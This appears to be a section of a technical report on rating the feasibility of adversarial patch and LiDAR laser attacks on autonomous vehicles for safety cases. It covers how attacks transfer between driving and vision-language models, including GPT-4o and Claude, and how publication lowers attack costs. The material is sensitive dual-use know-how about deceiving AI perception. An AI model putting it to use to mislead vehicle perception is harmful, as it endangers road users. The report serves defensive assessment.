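The case for fusion is stronger when judged by the knowledge an attack requires than by the money it requires. Khan and colleagues classify the work by Cao and colleagues as white-box, meaning the attackers had full access to the models, and the study by Tu and colleagues as gray-box, meaning they had partial knowledge, such as a model's architecture without its weights. An adversary who can get only public information would lack full access, although Cao and colleagues found that their objects also worked on fusion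 methods they were not designed for.

Fusion hardly helps with the stop sign. LiDAR measures a sign's position and outline, and radar may detect the pole, but only the camera captures the colours and letters. A second sensor may confirm that something is standing at the junction but not that the car must stop, so a stored map is a better safeguard there. Some vehicles also lack the extra sensors. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, point to Tesla's driver-assistance systems, which deliberately omit LiDAR and radar. They also warn that fusion can amplify an error from one sensor instead of correcting it.

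Only seven of the 48 studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed attack systems with fused sensors, and three of those manipulate a single sensor. Many studies of single sensors recommend fusion without testing whether it would have stopped their own attack. The small number of attacks on fused systems is weak evidence that such attacks are hard, because researchers rarely get access to commercial fusion software, and testing several sensors at once takes expensive equipment and expertise in several fields.

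A manufacturer can run the missing test itself by printing a range of objects, placing them in the lane at several distances and in different light, and recording which ones the complete vehicle fails to brake for. If one of those objects costs $500 to design and print, the $94,050 figure no longer matters.

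## Rescoring after attacks transfer and tools are published

The patch scored 11 points and the laser 31 on the assumption that the attacker is the first and has to find out what deceives the vehicle. Once that attacker publishes or sells the result, a follower can repeat the attack with less time and less skill. An attack's score can therefore fall sharply years after a vehicle's approval, although the vehicle is the same and nobody has invented a new attack. An assessor has to decide which attacker a score describes, and the scale in ISO/SAE 21434 has only one column for both.

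### Two scores for one attack

Laboratories that test smart cards score every attack in two parts. Identification is the effort of creating the attack and showing that it works, and exploitation is the effort of repeating it on another card once the method is known. According to Common Criteria (2013), a revision in December 2007 introduced the explicit instruction to add the two subtotals.

In a talk on testing secure chips, Thiebeauld (2015) rated an attack that extracts an AES key from a chip by statistical analysis:

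| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | under a month: 3 | under a day: 3 |
| Expertise | expert: 5 | proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge of the chip | critical: 6 | public: 0 |
| Samples needed | fewer than ten: 0 | fewer than ten: 0 |
| Equipment | specialised: 3 | specialised: 4 |
| Subtotal | 17 | 9 |

The total is 26. On the scale in slides from GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips, this means the chip resists attackers with "moderate" potential, five points short of the top band. The first attacker needed closely guarded information, but the follower can read about it, so that factor falls from six points to none. The table also gives a day of repetition the same three points as a month of development, so a chip that takes a day to attack every time earns as much credit for time as one that delays only the first attacker by a month.

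According to GlobalPlatform, the general manual behind carmakers' scale combines the two phases, while the smart-card method separates them. The EU has kept the smart-card method for its own certification scheme, in ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2025). Carmakers use a single value for elapsed time to cover both phases, and that value depends on which attacker the rater has in mind.

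### The follower's score

Breier and Hou calculated how much publishing an attack changes its feasibility rating for a car's electronics. Their most striking example is an electromagnetic pulse that disturbs a chip while it checks the software it is about to start or install. The first attacker may need up to six months (17 points), an expert's skill (6) and specialised equipment (4). He works on his own part, so access adds no points, and the total of 27 gives a very low feasibility rating. A follower with the published procedure needs about a week (1 point). He still needs an expert's skill, because the right position and timing differ from target to target, but his total falls to 11, which gives a high feasibility rating. If the attack could kill someone, its risk value would rise from 2 to 5 in the standard's example matrix.

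The same follower scores 15 (medium) if he has only a workshop's access to the car, and 21 (low) if he must remove and replace the part without the owner noticing. The same attack on the same chip can therefore get any of the four ratings.

Breier and Hou therefore tell assessors to rate a known attack for the follower, unless evidence shows that each attacker has to repeat the slow work on each unit. Their reason is that cars can stay in service for well over a decade, and in that time procedures, settings and extracted secrets reach other people. For a weakness that all units share, they also set access to unlimited. This rule, like their rule on test evidence, was written for electronics but also suits a shared perception model.

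The illustrative scores below apply the rule to the report's two running examples. The laser follower works from a published description and buys the equipment. The patch follower receives a finished design and prints it.

| Factor | Laser, first attacker | Laser, follower | Patch, first attacker | Patch, follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 17 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Specialist expertise | 6 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
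| Knowledge of the item | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Equipment | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 31 | 12 | 11 | 1 |
| Attack feasibility rating | very low | high | high | high |

The laser follower's rating depends on two guesses, whether he still needs an expert and whether he needs a month. He scores 15 if he needs only the expert and 18 if he needs both, and either score gives a medium rating. LiDAR units differ in design, so a follower whose target has a different unit from the one in the paper may have to repeat much of the first attacker's work. A developer who claims this should support it with a test on the unit in its own vehicle.

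The ratings in the last row are a poor guide to who gains from publication. The laser's rating rises from very low to high, but the same adversaries in the profile table can use it as before. The criminal group could already carry it out, and the prankster, with $200 and no training, still can't. The patch's rating doesn't change, but the prankster can now use it because the follower's version needs only a layman, a day and a printer. An assessor who looks only for changes in the rating would reopen the laser case and miss the patch.

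Publication, however, would make robbing a single lorry profitable. The group's first laser attack cost $82,000, against an expected return of $25,000 from one lorry. A follower would need only one week of skilled work, about $3,000, and the same $10,000 of equipment, for a total of $13,000.

### Spreading the cost of development

The follower also spends less money. As with the shared calculation in the Logjam attack, each of $n$ uses costs $F/n + m$ on average, where $F$ is now the cost of developing the attack and $m$ the cost of each use. Suppose a patch costs $20,000 to develop and $50 to print and put up. Attacking one sign costs $20,050, and attacking a thousand costs an average of $70 each. A follower who gets the design for free pays $50 even for a single sign.

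All three figures describe the same patch and the same vehicle. The $20,050 figure is right for an attacker who starts from nothing and wants to stop one particular car. It is hundreds of times too high for a group that plans many attacks, or for any later attacker.

Selling the attack falls between the two. A seller who expects $b$ buyers can recover his development cost by charging each of them $F/b$. With 100 buyers, that is $200, and a buyer's first sign costs him $250. This exceeds the prankster's $200 budget, but with 400 buyers the price falls to $50 and his first sign costs $100. Whether the vehicle is protected from him at that stage depends on the size of the market, which the developer does not control.

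The average can also mislead in the other direction. An attacker who must spend $20,000 before the first use can't start with $70, however many signs he plans to treat. The threshold should be compared with $F + m$ for an adversary who develops his own attack, and with the price of getting the attack from someone else for all other adversaries.

### Transfer between research models

An attack design that works on only one car model spreads its development cost over that model's sales. If it also works on other models, $n$ grows, and the attacker may not need a car of the target model. Several recent studies measure how far attacks transfer.

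Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, tested whether patches transfer between three open-source driving models that take camera images and describe in words what the car should do. They developed a patch on each model and tried it on the other two in CARLA, a driving simulator. In one scenario, the car approached a pedestrian crossing at 30 km/h with the patch on a bus shelter. In the other, it drove along a motorway at 85 km/h past a billboard carrying the patch. A patch succeeded when the model recommended the unsafe action, such as speeding up towards the pedestrian.

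The crossing gave these success rates over five runs for each pairing:

| Patch developed on | Tested on Dolphins | Tested on OmniDrive | Tested on LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| OmniDrive | 61.7% | 84.4% | 68.5% |
| LeapVAD | 65.2% | 72.1% | 71.7% |

Fernandez and colleagues sum this up with a transfer rate. If $s_{ij}$ is the success rate on model $j$ of a patch developed on model $i$, then

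$$T_{ij} = \frac{s_{ij}}{s_{ii}}$$

A value of 1 means the patch loses no effectiveness when it moves to another model. The paper reports values from 0.73 to 0.91 at the crossing and 0.75 to 0.92 on the motorway. One entry in each set is too low by the paper's own formula. The patch from LeapVAD did slightly better on OmniDrive (72.1%) than on LeapVAD itself (71.7%), which gives a rate of about 1.0. The paper prints 0.85, which is 72.1% divided by OmniDrive's 84.4% instead of LeapVAD's 71.7%.

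The transfer rate is a ratio and doesn't measure how strong the original attack was, so a patch that works 2% of the time on both models gets a perfect score. The absolute rates here are also high, but they count advice, and no car crashed. The sample is small, with five runs per pairing and 8 to 12 similar frames from each run.

When the vehicle combined the predictions of the three models, attack success fell by only 8 to 15 percentage points, to between 58% and 64%. Fernandez and colleagues trace more than three quarters of the weakness to the part of each model that turns the image into numbers. Carmakers tend to take such parts ready-made from public projects, which gives every attacker a free, close copy of the most vulnerable component. An assessor should treat knowledge of that component as public, even if the rest of the design is secret.

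Another way to get a patch to transfer is to develop it on several detectors together. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) developed a patch called AdvAD on two detectors and evaluated it on those two and a third, SSD. On a standard collection of photographs, SSD's detection score (mean average precision, where higher is better) was 52 to 57 with a plain white, grey or random patch in the picture, 37 with the best patch developed on a single detector, and 32 with AdvAD. Developing on one detector thus accounted for most of the drop, and the second detector added about five points. When SSD was among the detectors used for development, its score fell as low as 21, so the patch was weaker against a detector it was not developed on. Zhu and colleagues also printed the patch and photographed it on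 vehicles and people, but they show only pictures of these tests and give no success rates.

P³A, presented in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), needs only one detector. Cao and colleagues also criticise the usual way of measuring an attack's success. A patch may make a detector split one pedestrian into several overlapping boxes, or draw a box around the upper body alone, which sharply lowers the detection score even though a car would still brake for what is left. They count an attack as successful only if no box touches the person. An image counts as a success when at least one person in it vanishes this way, so crowded pictures make the attacker's task easier.

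By this measure, they put the success rate on unfamiliar detectors at up to 52%, but their results for individual pairs range from 31% to 86%. The same patch reached 44% on one detector and 86% on another. An attacker who can't examine the target doesn't know which rate to expect. All of these patches existed only as digital images pasted into photographs.

In *PhysPatch*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2025) attacked general-purpose systems such as GPT-4o, which can describe a street scene in words and have been proposed for driving by some researchers. They used public image models to develop patches covering about 1% of a picture, inserted the patches in 992 street scenes and asked each system which object mattered most for the car's next move. The patches were meant to make the system report a stop sign that wasn't there, and they succeeded in 40.3% of scenes with GPT-4o, 26.1% with GPT-4.1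 and 14.5% with Claude Sonnet 4. When the software first removed suspicious areas with PAD, the patch defence that takes about 30 seconds per image, the rates for the six systems tested fell to between 7.6% and 16.8%.

Guo and colleagues excluded models built for driving, arguing that they work only in narrow conditions, so we can infer little from their results about vehicles now on the road. A more useful finding is that two patches other researchers had made for simpler recognition software fooled GPT-4o in fewer than 2% of scenes. Patches transfer well when the attacker has correctly guessed the target's model family, and hardly at all otherwise.

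### Why production cars looked harder to fool

These numbers seem to contradict the tests of Wang and colleagues, whose transferred stickers hid the sign from production cars in only 6.67% of runs. Much of the gap arises because one study counts runs and the other counts frames. In the work of Fernandez and colleagues, a transferred patch changed the model's advice in 65% to 79% of frames. If a car that stores each sign it reads had ten independent chances to read one, a patch with that success rate at each chance would keep the sign hidden on only about 1% to 10% of approaches.

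The calculation treats every car alike, although the stickers fooled only one of the four production cars. This is probably partly because the research models resemble one another. They share public components and training pictures, while a carmaker trains its sign recognition on its own data. Sunlight and printing also weaken real stickers but don't affect simulated or digitally pasted ones.

A developer can check at little cost whether released patches work on its own vehicle. It can use its perception software to test every patch that researchers have released on thousands of recorded images overnight, then print the few that do best and drive past them. If a released patch succeeds, the development cost for that attack is zero, since somebody else has already paid it. If all of them fail, the result applies only to those patches.

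### Code, simulators and cheaper equipment

Publication lowers the cost of an attack in steps. For the patch, the window of opportunity stays at 1 point and the equipment at 0, so only time and expertise change:

| What anyone can obtain | Time | Expertise | Total | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers about attacks on other models | 4 | 6 | 11 | An expert with a month |
| A paper about this car model | 1 | 6 | 8 | An expert with a week |
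| Working code for the attack | 1 | 3 | 5 | A proficient user with a week |
| The finished pattern | 0 | 0 | 1 | A layman with a day |

These scores are also illustrative. All four steps rate high on the scale, which is another reason to track the adversary's limits as well as the rating.

Each of these steps has happened for research models. General-purpose attack libraries such as CleverHans, Foolbox and IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox have offered ready-made versions of common attacks since the late 2010s. Cao and colleagues compared P³A with 13 earlier patch attacks, using the original patches where the inventors had released them. There is less evidence for production cars. Wang and colleagues had no released code for any of the three sticker attacks they tested. The missing code was a real obstacle in 2024, but only until somebody wrote it.

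Simulators lower the cost of testing attacks. *Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Anagnostopoulos, Kapsali and colleagues, 2025) describes open-source software that links a driving simulator with simulators for traffic and for radio messages between vehicles. The user describes the scene and the attack in a single file, and the software sets up and coordinates the rest. It can alter LiDAR data, forge messages from other cars and shift a vehicle's reported position.

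The framework's LiDAR attacks change the recorded points directly, leave the simulated street unchanged, and require full access to the detector. They show a user what false points would do to a detector, but not how to produce those points with a laser from the roadside, which was the costly part of the laser attack. Someone repeating that attack with the framework would need less time than the first attacker but the same equipment. The framework is more useful to a developer, who has the detector and needs to test many kinds of error to find out which ones matter.

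Falling equipment prices affect attacks that use light more than software does. The infrared lamp that cost under $50 replaced a projector that cost at least 200 times as much. If the price of a LiDAR rig fell similarly, from $10,000 to $50, a follower's total cost would drop from about $13,000 to about $3,000, nearly all of it labour. The attack-potential score would stay at 12 as long as the assessor still classed the rig as specialised.

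A method that needs less information lowers an attack's score, as a leak of that information would. In *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems*, ud din and Ahmed (2026) simulated an attack on a car's internal network that requires no design data. It scored 13 points less than a version that does, which moved it from low to high feasibility. The attack targets messages inside the car, not its perception, but the scoring does not depend on that difference.

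### What happened with car theft

Nobody has recorded a wave of attacks on vehicle perception, so the nearest evidence on how fast copycats appear comes from car theft. Hyundai and Kia sold millions of cars in the United States without an immobiliser, the electronic lock that stops an engine from starting without the right key. Among 2015 models, immobilisers were standard on about 26% of the two brands' cars, compared with 96% of other makers' cars. Thieves in Milwaukee were exploiting this weakness by 2021, and TikTok videos spread the method across the country in the summer of 2022.

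Theft claims for Hyundais and Kias rose from about one per 1,000 insured cars in the first half of 2020 to about eleven in the first half of 2023, according to the Highway Loss Data Institute, which analyses American insurers' records. The cars had not changed, and the cheapest attack already cost almost nothing in 2020. Thefts were rare then because few people knew the method, so anyone judging the cars' security by the number of thefts would have found nothing alarming.

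Many of the thieves were teenagers who wanted a ride and a video, like the prankster in the profile table, and gained little money. By February 2023, US regulators had linked the thefts to at least 14 crashes and eight deaths. An estimate based on the attacker's expected gain would have left out most of this group.

Other thieves buy ready-made devices. A relay device passes the radio signal from a key inside a house to the car outside, which then unlocks. A CAN-injection device connects to the car's internal wiring and forges the message that a valid key is present. In 2023 the researchers Ian Tabor and Ken Tindell described one of these, hidden in the case of a Bluetooth speaker, after thieves had taken Tabor's Toyota in 2022. Sellers asked up to €5,000 for such devices, and the parts cost about $10.

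The gap between these two prices compensates the seller for development and risk, and reflects the lack of competitors. A later attacker therefore pays between the price of the parts and the price of the box, and pays less if the design leaks. The British government said in February 2025 that electronic devices played a part in about 40% of vehicle thefts in England and Wales, and proposed making it a crime to possess them.

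A ban of that kind can raise the follower's risk when the attack needs a distinctive object. It would do less against a patch, which can be shared as an image file and needs only a printer. A published patch may still attract fewer followers than a published theft method, because a stolen car is worth thousands of dollars to the thief, while most people gain nothing from making a car miss a stop sign. The Hyundai and Kia cases suggest that an assessor shouldn't rely on that difference for adversaries who act for fun.

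### AI systems in place of experts

Expertise accounts for 6 of the patch's 11 points, and AI systems may be able to supply some of it. Guo and colleagues used GPT-4o to choose a realistic spot for the patch in each street scene and to draw the picture that the patch imitates, two small jobs that a person would otherwise have done. The attack also worked against GPT-4o. Specialists still had to develop the method.

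The stronger evidence covers only computer networks and software. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organisations, with the AI doing 80% to 90% of the work and people stepping in at a few decisions. A US government contest that ended in August 2025 asked teams to build systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. The finalists' systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43, at an average of about $152 per task. Newer systems are more capable than those used in either case.

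How far this carries over to roadside attacks depends on which part of the work is hard. AI systems are good at programming tasks such as rebuilding a published sticker attack from its description, but someone still has to drive past a printed sign at noon and at dusk to learn whether it works. If an AI system could take a layman through the development of a patch in a week, the attack would score 2 points, 1 for time and 1 for access, which is exactly what the prankster can supply.

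A developer could measure how much an AI assistant helps an attacker. It could ask two groups of untrained people to make a patch that fools its software, give one group an assistant, and compare how long they take and how often they succeed. The result would apply to the assistants available that year, so the assessor would need to date it, as with prices.

### Whether publication helps the makers as well

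Publishing an attack also informs manufacturers, and the usual defence of publishing is that they repair a weakness faster when everyone knows about it. A few vehicle cases support this. In July 2015 two researchers stopped a Jeep remotely for a magazine article, and Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles three days after it appeared. The researchers had already been sharing their findings with the company for about nine months. In November 2024 another pair of researchers told Subaru about a flaw in a website its staff used, and the company fixed the flaw within a day.

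How quickly a manufacturer can fix a flaw depends on where the flaw is. Subaru could correct its own server, but Hyundai and Kia had to change software in about 8.3 million cars. They announced the free update in February 2023, more than half a year after the videos had spread, and owners had to bring their cars in for it. The Highway Loss Data Institute later found that updated cars had about half as many theft claims as similar cars without the update.

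The time to a repair has a direct effect on the attacker's average cost. Suppose a group uses an attack $r$ times a day and the manufacturer ends its usefulness after $d$ days. The average cost per use is then

$$\frac{F}{r\,d} + m$$

With a patch that costs $20,000 to develop and $50 for each sign, an attacker who alters ten signs a day pays an average of about $55 a sign when the repair takes a year, $117 when it takes a month and $2,050 when it takes a day. A manufacturer that can update every car overnight makes attacks on a whole series far more expensive, without making its perception harder to fool. This works only against groups that pay for development themselves. A follower who gets the design for free still pays $50 a sign, and a fast repair only shortens the time the patch works.

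The formula also assumes that a repair forces the attacker to spend $F$ again, which may not be true for perception. The obvious repair is to retrain the model on pictures that contain the published pattern, but an attacker may then need only a variation of it. Replacing the model is no guarantee either. Cao and colleagues found that patches developed on YOLOv2, a detector from 2016, still hid a person from YOLOv5, a detector from 2020, in 36% of images. Before an assessor accepts that a repair restores the first attacker's cost, people who know how the repair works should try to get around it, as with any other defence.

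Secrecy would not restore that price either. Breier and Hou rate knowledge of a component as public unless evidence shows that the attacker needs controlled information they can't recover from a second-hand part. A sticker that fools a car works whether or not a paper describes it, and someone who finds it privately can sell it without the manufacturer knowing. Publication lets pranksters use the attack sooner, but it also gives the developer a chance to fix the fault before anyone else buys the attack.

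## Writing the safety argument and keeping it current

Once a patch design can spread as an image file, a developer who claims that attacks cost too much must state in the safety case which attacker the claim covers, when it was last known to be true, and who will notice when it stops being true. An assessor can then check these statements. Several standards and regulations affect what the safety case must contain, but none is known to set a minimum attack cost.

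### What the standards and regulations ask for

In the EU and many other countries, a carmaker must meet UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) to get type approval. Two entries in its list of threats come close to a physical attack on perception. One is "interference with short range wireless systems or sensors", and its listed mitigation is security controls on systems with remote access. The other includes manipulating the information that a sensor collects, for example with a magnet near a gearbox sensor, and its listed mitigation is to prevent and detect unauthorised access. Neither mitigation would stop the sign attacker, who never touches the vehicle or connects to it.

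A manufacturer can't use this mismatch as a reason to ignore stickers. The regulation requires a risk assessment that also covers "any other relevant risk", and if a listed mitigation is irrelevant or insufficient, the manufacturer has to find another. The approval authority then tests a sample vehicle, concentrating on the risks that the manufacturer rated high, so understating an attack's feasibility makes the authority less likely to test it.

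The regulation contains no attacker-cost figure, but an approval authority could include one in its "minimum performance levels." Before it first grants approvals, an authority has to tell the other authorities which levels it applies to each requirement, and they can comment.

Carmakers commonly use ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), to meet the regulation. The standard calls for a cybersecurity case, which it defines as a "structured argument supported by evidence to state that risks are not unreasonable". An independent assessment of this case informs the decision to release the product. The standard expresses risk in terms of attack feasibility and impact, so an attack's dollar cost can't replace the feasibility rating. It can be evidence for that rating, because the standard doesn't prescribe a rating method.

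New UN rules for automated driving make the safety case central. The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). For one of the two texts, provisionally UN Regulation No. 185, a notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the countries concerned six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will enter into force, probably at the end of January 2027.

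Japan's representative said that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring on the road than on strict pass/fail tests, according to meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), on a website that tracks vehicle regulations. A cost threshold is a pass/fail criterion, so the developer would probably have to set one. Authorities may still require demonstrations, audits or additional testing to substantiate a safety claim, according to the law firm Sidley's article *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

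It is less clear whether a manufacturer would have to report a successful patch attack under these rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal to extend reporting from cases where a safety-relevant control unit is compromised to any cybersecurity threat to such a unit. A patch doesn't compromise a control unit, so only the wider wording could cover it, and only if the authority agrees that deceiving a camera threatens the control unit that processes its images.

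In the United States, developers can follow UL 4600, a voluntary safety-case standard for autonomous products. Its publisher, ULSE, notes that no mandatory federal regulations apply specifically to automated vehicles. The 2023 edition, available from the standards institute ANSI, covers foreseeable misuse and physical attacks such as damage to a sensor. It omits the details of information security, apart from a general requirement for a security plan and some prompts specific to autonomous vehicles. A sticker on a sign fits neither category, since it doesn't damage a sensor or break into a computer. The standard describes its lists of topics as non-exhaustive, so the developer should still include sticker attacks in the safety case.

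ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI components in road vehicles. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) reports that ISO/PAS 8800 recommends redundancy, robustness testing and more varied training data to address the weaknesses of neural networks. The paper also notes that UL 4600 names adversarial vulnerabilities and requires rigorous justification of safety claims. ISO/TS 5083, from 2025, gives guidance on designing and validating automated driving systems. Both ISO documents are voluntary, and neither is known to contain an attacker-cost figure.

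### The claim and its parts

A developer who wants to use a cost threshold therefore has to propose and defend it. The top claim might read:

> When this vehicle runs software version 4.2 on the roads and in the weather its developer allows, no roadside attack within the attached adversary profile makes it enter a junction without stopping in more than 1 of 100 passes. This claim expires on 1 October 2028, or earlier if an event on the attached list occurs.

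Six sub-claims support it, and each depends on an assumption that may turn out to be false.

| Part | Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | The profile describes the people the vehicle must withstand | Crime records, earlier misuse of vehicles | Nobody with a larger budget has a reason to attack |
| Scope of attacks | The list covers every kind of roadside attack that could cause the hazard | Analysis of each sensor, published attacks | The analysis has not missed a way to deceive the vehicle |
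| Threshold | Exceeding this budget is enough, given the possible harm | Impact rating, risk matrix | The authority accepts the same limit |
| Cheapest known attack | No known attack within the budget works often enough | Tests on this vehicle, follower's prices | The tests include the attacker's best conditions |
| Search for cheaper attacks | Capable people searched and found none | Red-team logs, physical limits, certificates | Future attackers will not have better ideas than the testers |
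| Residual risk | A named person accepts what remains | Signed decision with reasons | Monitoring will reveal any change |

The carmaker usually has to assemble this evidence from its suppliers. Song, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *An Orchestration Model for TARA across Vehicle Manufacturers and Suppliers*, propose that suppliers analyse their own systems and the carmaker then re-rates the harm for the whole vehicle, which a camera supplier can't judge.

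An assessor should ask which attackers the adversary profile leaves out, and why. A developer that excludes state attackers should say so. It also helps to check which single entry would reverse the result if changed by one step. For example, if the criminal group could carry out the laser attack in six months but not in one, the claim depends on the one-month limit, and the developer has to explain why the group would give up after a month.

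The assessor should find out where the list of attacks in scope came from. A list copied from published papers omits attacks nobody has tried. Lists of laser attacks, for example, omitted mirrors. It is safer to start from what could reach each sensor from the roadside, and the developer should justify every exclusion.

The assessor should ask for dated documents showing whether the developer set the threshold before or after learning what the known attacks cost. A developer who knows that the cheapest attack costs $10,000 can choose a threshold of $9,000 and pass.

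The assessor needs to check whether the price of the cheapest known attack applies to the first attacker or to someone copying it, and which software version, lighting and speed the developer tested. If the developer dismissed an attack because it rarely works, the assessor also needs its success rate per pass.

An assessor reviewing the search for cheaper attacks should ask how many separate teams took part, how long they worked, what access they had and whether they knew the defences. Near misses are also worth reading about, because a team whose patch hid the sign for four fifths of the approach may have stopped shortly before finding one that worked.

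Finally, the assessor should ask who accepted the residual risk, and whether that person saw the follower's price or only the first attacker's.

The top claim depends on all six sub-claims being true. An assessor who treats the sub-claims as independent and is 90% confident in each can be only about 53% confident that all six are true. The calculation is crude, but it shows why the assessor should spend the most time on the weakest sub-claim, usually the one about the search for cheaper attacks.

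### No credit for untested resistance

A developer will often have a defence but no test of it when the assessment is due. For chips, Breier and Hou give no credit for resistance in that case. They may give credit for two kinds of evidence. Documented evidence summarises an evaluation of the exact function and configuration in use. Demonstrated evidence consists of test results, for hardware and software like those in production, that the assessors can review themselves.

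Their example gateway computer has a security module that stores secret keys, which an attacker might recover by measuring the module's power consumption. With an evaluation summary from the supplier, this attack scores 27 points and has a risk value of 2. If the supplier says only that the module has countermeasures, the same attack on the same chip scores 8 points and has a risk value of 5. They justify this strictness with examples of countermeasures that looked sound on paper but had flaws. One detected single changed bits but failed against lasers, which typically flip several neighbouring bits. Another shuffled the order of a calculation but leaked information while generating the order.

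Perception defences have a similar record, since adaptive attackers broke most of those researchers examined. But Breier and Hou wrote their rules for electronics, so an assessor needs a separate argument for each rule before applying it to a camera or a LiDAR.

The rule that carries over best is to rate a known attack by how hard it is for a later attacker to repeat. The rule makes an exception for slow work that each attacker has to redo on every unit, but this should rarely apply to an adversarial patch, because cars in a series share one perception model. The exception probably doesn't apply to attacking a second car with the same LiDAR either.

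The rule of treating access to a shared weakness as unlimited carries over only in part, because someone still has to put the patch beside the road or aim the laser from there. The roadside step should keep its points, 1 for the patch and 4 for the laser.

The no-credit rule carries over in principle, but its default scores come from attacks on chips. For perception, the assessor could take the cheapest published attack that achieved system-level success on a comparable vehicle and assume that it works on this one until a test shows otherwise. This can underrate cars that resist the attack. Three of the four production cars in the tests by Wang and colleagues resisted every sticker, yet before those tests they would have received the same rating as the vulnerable car. The developer can correct such a rating by testing the stickers on its own car, which costs little compared with developing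 a vehicle.

Evidence for a camera must be more detailed than evidence for a chip. Demonstrated evidence should state the software version, light, speed, number of passes and highest plausible success rate, and it is out of date once the developer retrains the model. The rule also does not cover attacks that nobody has thought of, so finding them remains part of the search for cheaper attacks.

### The two cases against one target

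If the developer sets a TAF of "low or below", an example from Breier and Hou, every attack must score at least 20 points. A vehicle that misses this target also falls short of the 25 points that the standard's example matrix would require for an attack that can kill.

| | Patch on a stop sign | Laser against LiDAR |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Enters the junction without stopping | Hits an obstacle it did not detect |
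| First attacker's cost | $12,050 | $82,000 |
| First attacker's score | 11, high feasibility: fails | 31, very low feasibility: passes |
| Follower's cost | $50 | $13,000 |
| Follower's score | 1, high feasibility: fails | 12, high feasibility: fails |
| Evidence that could change the result | Patches fail on this vehicle at road speed | The published method needs months of new work on this LiDAR |

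The patch fails immediately. Pavlitska and colleagues give a milder rating to a similar attack, in which a sticker on a vehicle makes the software see an empty road. They rate its feasibility as medium, because the attacker needs physical proximity, and its risk as high. A medium rating would also miss the target, but an assessor can't tell from such a brief reason how much time, skill or equipment the raters assumed.

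The vehicle passes against the laser if the safety case describes only the first attacker, but it fails against a follower, even on the higher estimates of the follower's score, 15 and 18. To pass, the developer would have to show that a follower needs more than a month of work on the vehicle's particular LiDAR, which would raise the time score from 1 to 17. The criminal group could carry out the attack in any case, so a developer that names this group as its adversary can't rely on the first attacker's score.

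### What the developer can do next

The developer can redesign the vehicle, restrict where and how it drives, make it detect attacks and stop safely, or retain the risk openly.

A redesign that only makes a new patch harder to develop doesn't help against a follower, who can print an existing design. Printing one takes hardly any time, no skill or secret knowledge, and only ordinary equipment, so the follower would score 10 even if access were as difficult as the scale allows. To meet the target, the developer has to make the known patches stop working. A map of stop signs that takes priority over the camera would stop patches from hiding signs, but only where the map is up to date. An attacker could look for a junction where the road authority has just put up a new sign.

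A redesign can raise the follower's score for the laser attack. Suppose a new LiDAR forced him to build his own electronics, raising that part of his score from 4 points to 7, and made access difficult, raising that part from 4 to 10. His total would rise from 12 to 21, and the vehicle would just meet the target. Under the no-credit rule, the developer can't count the extra points until somebody has tested the new sensor.

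Restricting the vehicle's speed could lower the requirement to 14 points, if a slower vehicle could cause only moderate injuries. The laser follower would meet that requirement with 15 points if it still needs an expert, but otherwise its 12 points would still be too few. The developer could test this by asking a competent non-expert to repeat the published attack on a closed track.

At a lower speed, the attacker also has to keep the obstacle hidden until the vehicle is closer to it. The vehicle in the experiment by Sato and colleagues had a braking distance of 20 metres at 60 km/h. At 30 km/h, it would need about 5 metres, so the laser would have to hide the obstacle for another 15 metres of the approach. The published success rate covers the approach only down to 20 metres, so the developer would have to test the remaining 15 metres.

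The vehicle could also monitor its sensors for evidence of an attack, such as a LiDAR that suddenly loses an object the camera still sees, and stop safely. UN Regulation No. 155 already requires measures to detect and prevent attacks. But a cautious detector causes needless stops. With one false alarm per 1,000 hours, a fleet of 10,000 vehicles that each drive 10 hours a day would make 100 needless stops daily. A safe stop also helps the criminal group, which wants to stop the lorry and rob it, so the developer would have to treat a forced stop as a hazard with its own threshold. A detector may not catch the patch at all, because a road with a hidden sign looks to the software like a road without one.

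Under ISO/SAE 21434, a company can also retain a risk and record its reasons in a "cybersecurity claim". Breier and Hou's example of a retained risk concerns an interior light. Retaining the risk of a missed stop sign is much harder to justify, because UN Regulation No. 155 requires authorities to refuse approval if the manufacturer has not protected the vehicle against the risks it identified. Retaining the laser risk for six months, with a lower speed limit while the developer finishes a repair, would be easier to defend than retaining it for the vehicle's lifetime. Either way, the safety argument's top claim has to name the attack as an exception.

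### Monitoring and reopening the claim

UN Regulation No. 155 requires the manufacturer to keep monitoring for new attacks and weaknesses after approval, and to maintain a cybersecurity management system that covers the vehicle type until the last vehicle is off the road. At least once a year, the manufacturer must report the results to the authority and confirm that its mitigations still work. The authority can require a remedy, and it can withdraw the management system's certificate if the reporting or response is inadequate. The certificate must be renewed at least every three years.

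The regulation also expects manufacturers to detect attacks from vehicle data and logs. One car's log may not reveal a patch, but comparing logs from several cars can. If 40 cars detected a stop sign at a junction last week and the next 40 did not, something has changed there. Someone has to check the site, because the council may have removed the sign. The comparison fails if the patch was already there when the fleet's first car drove past.

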